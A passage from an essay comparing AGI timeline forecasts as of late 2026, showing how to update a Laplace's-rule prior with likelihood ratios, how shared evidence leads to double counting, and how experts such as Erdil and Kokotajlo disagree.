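| Surveys in 2023: 2047 | Too late on language and coding, too early on some other skills | Low, because researchers disagree by decades | Wording moves the date by 10 to 15 years or more |
| Metaculus in February 2026: 2031 | One early date missed, on an easier question | Moderate | Moved 29 years in six |
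| Biological anchors: about 2050, later 2040 | Badly underestimated progress in methods | Low | Depends on weights set by judgement |
| Task lengths: 2027 to 2033 | A recent forecast of a related trend was far too slow | High, if task length is the right measure | Steady trend, noisy measurements |
| AI Futures Project: 35% to 65% before 2028 | Gave under 4% to the speed-up it now infers | High | Moved by a year or more in three months |

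The more precise methods get their precision by assuming more about how AI will progress. If those assumptions are wrong, the forecast will be precise but wrong, so a forecaster can't simply choose the most informative method. The least informative method also has a drawback, because it ignores evidence that has repeatedly turned out to matter.

Several forecasting methods have moved towards earlier dates, but they are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they argue that this agreement makes the shift more convincing. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements, Epoch AI's capability index and Anthropic's employee surveys. Metaculus participants can read all of these, along with one another's forecasts. Davidson's compute-based estimate uses some of the same biological guesses as Cotra's model, and both researchers worked at Open Philanthropy. If METR's tasks misrepresent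 AI progress, several of the dates will be wrong together.

A reader of Epoch's comparison similarly complained that the forecasters had talked to one another and built on one another's models. This reader gave more weight to Davidson's framework because it stood outside the "echo chamber". The framework is more independent, but only because it ignores what AI systems can do. Independence is valuable when a method adds relevant information. Davidson's framework adds some from the history of other technologies, but that history can't correct an error in METR's estimate of how well AI writes software.

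### Combining a prior with what AI can do

Elapsed time is more useful as a starting point than as an alternative to these methods. A forecaster can begin with the 12% chance of AGI within ten years that Laplace's rule gives, then adjust it for what AI systems can do.

The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the present evidence is if AGI will arrive within ten years than if it will not. Suppose we could look at many histories like ours, and AI had abilities like today's by now in half of those where AGI arrived by 2036 and in a tenth of the others. The ratio would then be 5.

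A 12% chance is odds of 12 to 88, or about 0.136. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 0.68, and dividing that by 1.68 converts it back to a probability of about 41%. The table shows the same calculation for two lower starting probabilities from earlier calculations: 2.6%, from Davidson's preferred odds with calendar years, and about 6%, from counting growth in compute.

| Starting chance within ten years | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
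|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 2.6% | 12% | 35% |
| 6% | 6% | 24% | 56% |
| 12% | 12% | 41% | 73% |

Someone who starts at 12% can therefore end up anywhere from 12% to 73%, depending on the ratio. The prior matters too, since moving from 2.6% to 12% has about the same effect as a ratio of 5. But defensible ratios cover a wider range than the priors, and nobody can look up the right one. To choose it, a forecaster has to decide how closely proving theorems and writing software are connected to doing virtually every cognitive task, which is most of the original question about when AGI will arrive.

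The ratio should also count each piece of evidence only once. Suppose someone multiplies the odds by 5 because of METR's trend, and by another 5 because Metaculus gives an early date. If the Metaculus participants relied on METR's trend, the second step counts the same evidence again and raises the chance from 41% to 77%. Similarly, someone who starts from the 6% figure has already counted the growth in compute and should not include it in the ratio.

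Comparing current forecasts with Laplace's rule shows how much weight they put on AI's abilities. After seventy years without AGI, the rule gives odds of *n* to 71 that AGI will arrive within the next *n* years. A forecaster whose median is *n* years away gives even odds, and so has in effect multiplied the rule's odds by 71/*n*.

| Forecast | Chance by that date under Laplace's rule | Ratio needed |
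|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2047 (2023 survey) | 23% | 3.4 |
| 50% by 2040 | 16% | 5 |
| 50% by 2031 (Metaculus, February 2026) | 6.6% | 14 |
| 35% to 65% before 2028 (AI Futures Project) | 1.4% | 38 to 132 |

These ratios are a rough guide because the forecasts concern somewhat different events and each row covers a different period. Still, even the 2047 median requires a ratio well above 1. A forecaster who kept the original 12% would have to think that AI in 2026 looks just as it would if AGI were more than ten years away. That is hard to believe now that AI systems prove famous conjectures and complete a week's software work, though it would have been reasonable for much of the field's history.

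### The disagreement in November 2026

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

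Ege Erdil, who helped develop the version of Laplace's rule that doesn't need a unit of time, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Patel two weeks later, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. By the calculation above, a median of 2040 still implies that AI's present abilities are about five times as likely if full automation is that close as they would be otherwise. People who cite Erdil as a reason to ignore AGI for several decades have misunderstood this forecast, because its median is only 14 years after the debate.

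Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil can agree about the next set of test scores and still disagree about AGI, because they differ over how closely progress on benchmarks tracks progress toward human-level AI. Another high score will therefore do little to persuade Erdil. Better evidence would come from a company that lets AI systems choose its research questions and then either gets better results than its rivals or has to let people choose again.

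The best argument for short timelines is feedback. If AI already makes AI research much faster, the resulting systems should speed it up further, and extending past trends will give dates that are too late. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the most direct evidence that this feedback has begun. But AI may speed up writing code and running experiments much more than deciding which experiments are worth running, and the slower step would then limit the whole process. Compute could become another limit, since spending on training can't keep growing at its recent rate for another ten years.

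On balance, the recent evidence favours earlier dates than most researchers gave in 2023. AI has progressed faster than METR's original trend implied, and the speed-up at Anthropic, if it is real, surprised even people who expected AGI soon. But this doesn't make 2027 the most likely year for AGI, because the strongest evidence still comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the forecasts for 2027 depend on a feedback effect that outsiders have barely been able to measure.

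Even people who share a model can continue to disagree. Lifland and Kokotajlo have worked with the same data for years, but a commenter on their August update noticed that their medians had not converged. Lifland agreed that the gap had stayed about the same size and called this "somewhat concerning".

### Keeping a wide range of dates

When well-informed people disagree this much, an outsider has little basis for being sure which of them is right. Suppose someone starts at 12% and finds ratios of 1, 5 and 20 equally believable. Averaging the three results gives a 42% chance of AGI within ten years. This person should take seriously the possibility of AGI in the next few years, but still think it slightly more likely than not that AGI will arrive after 2036.

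Forecasters known for early dates have also given wide ranges. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then, so quoting 2028 or 2030 alone would misrepresent his forecast.

When a forecast range is as wide as 2027 to 2060, a government may use it as an excuse to prepare only for 2060, the most convenient date. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for several possible dates and deciding in advance what evidence should change the plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Tasks of about one work week are already within reach, and if METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months continues, the length would reach two weeks by early 2027.
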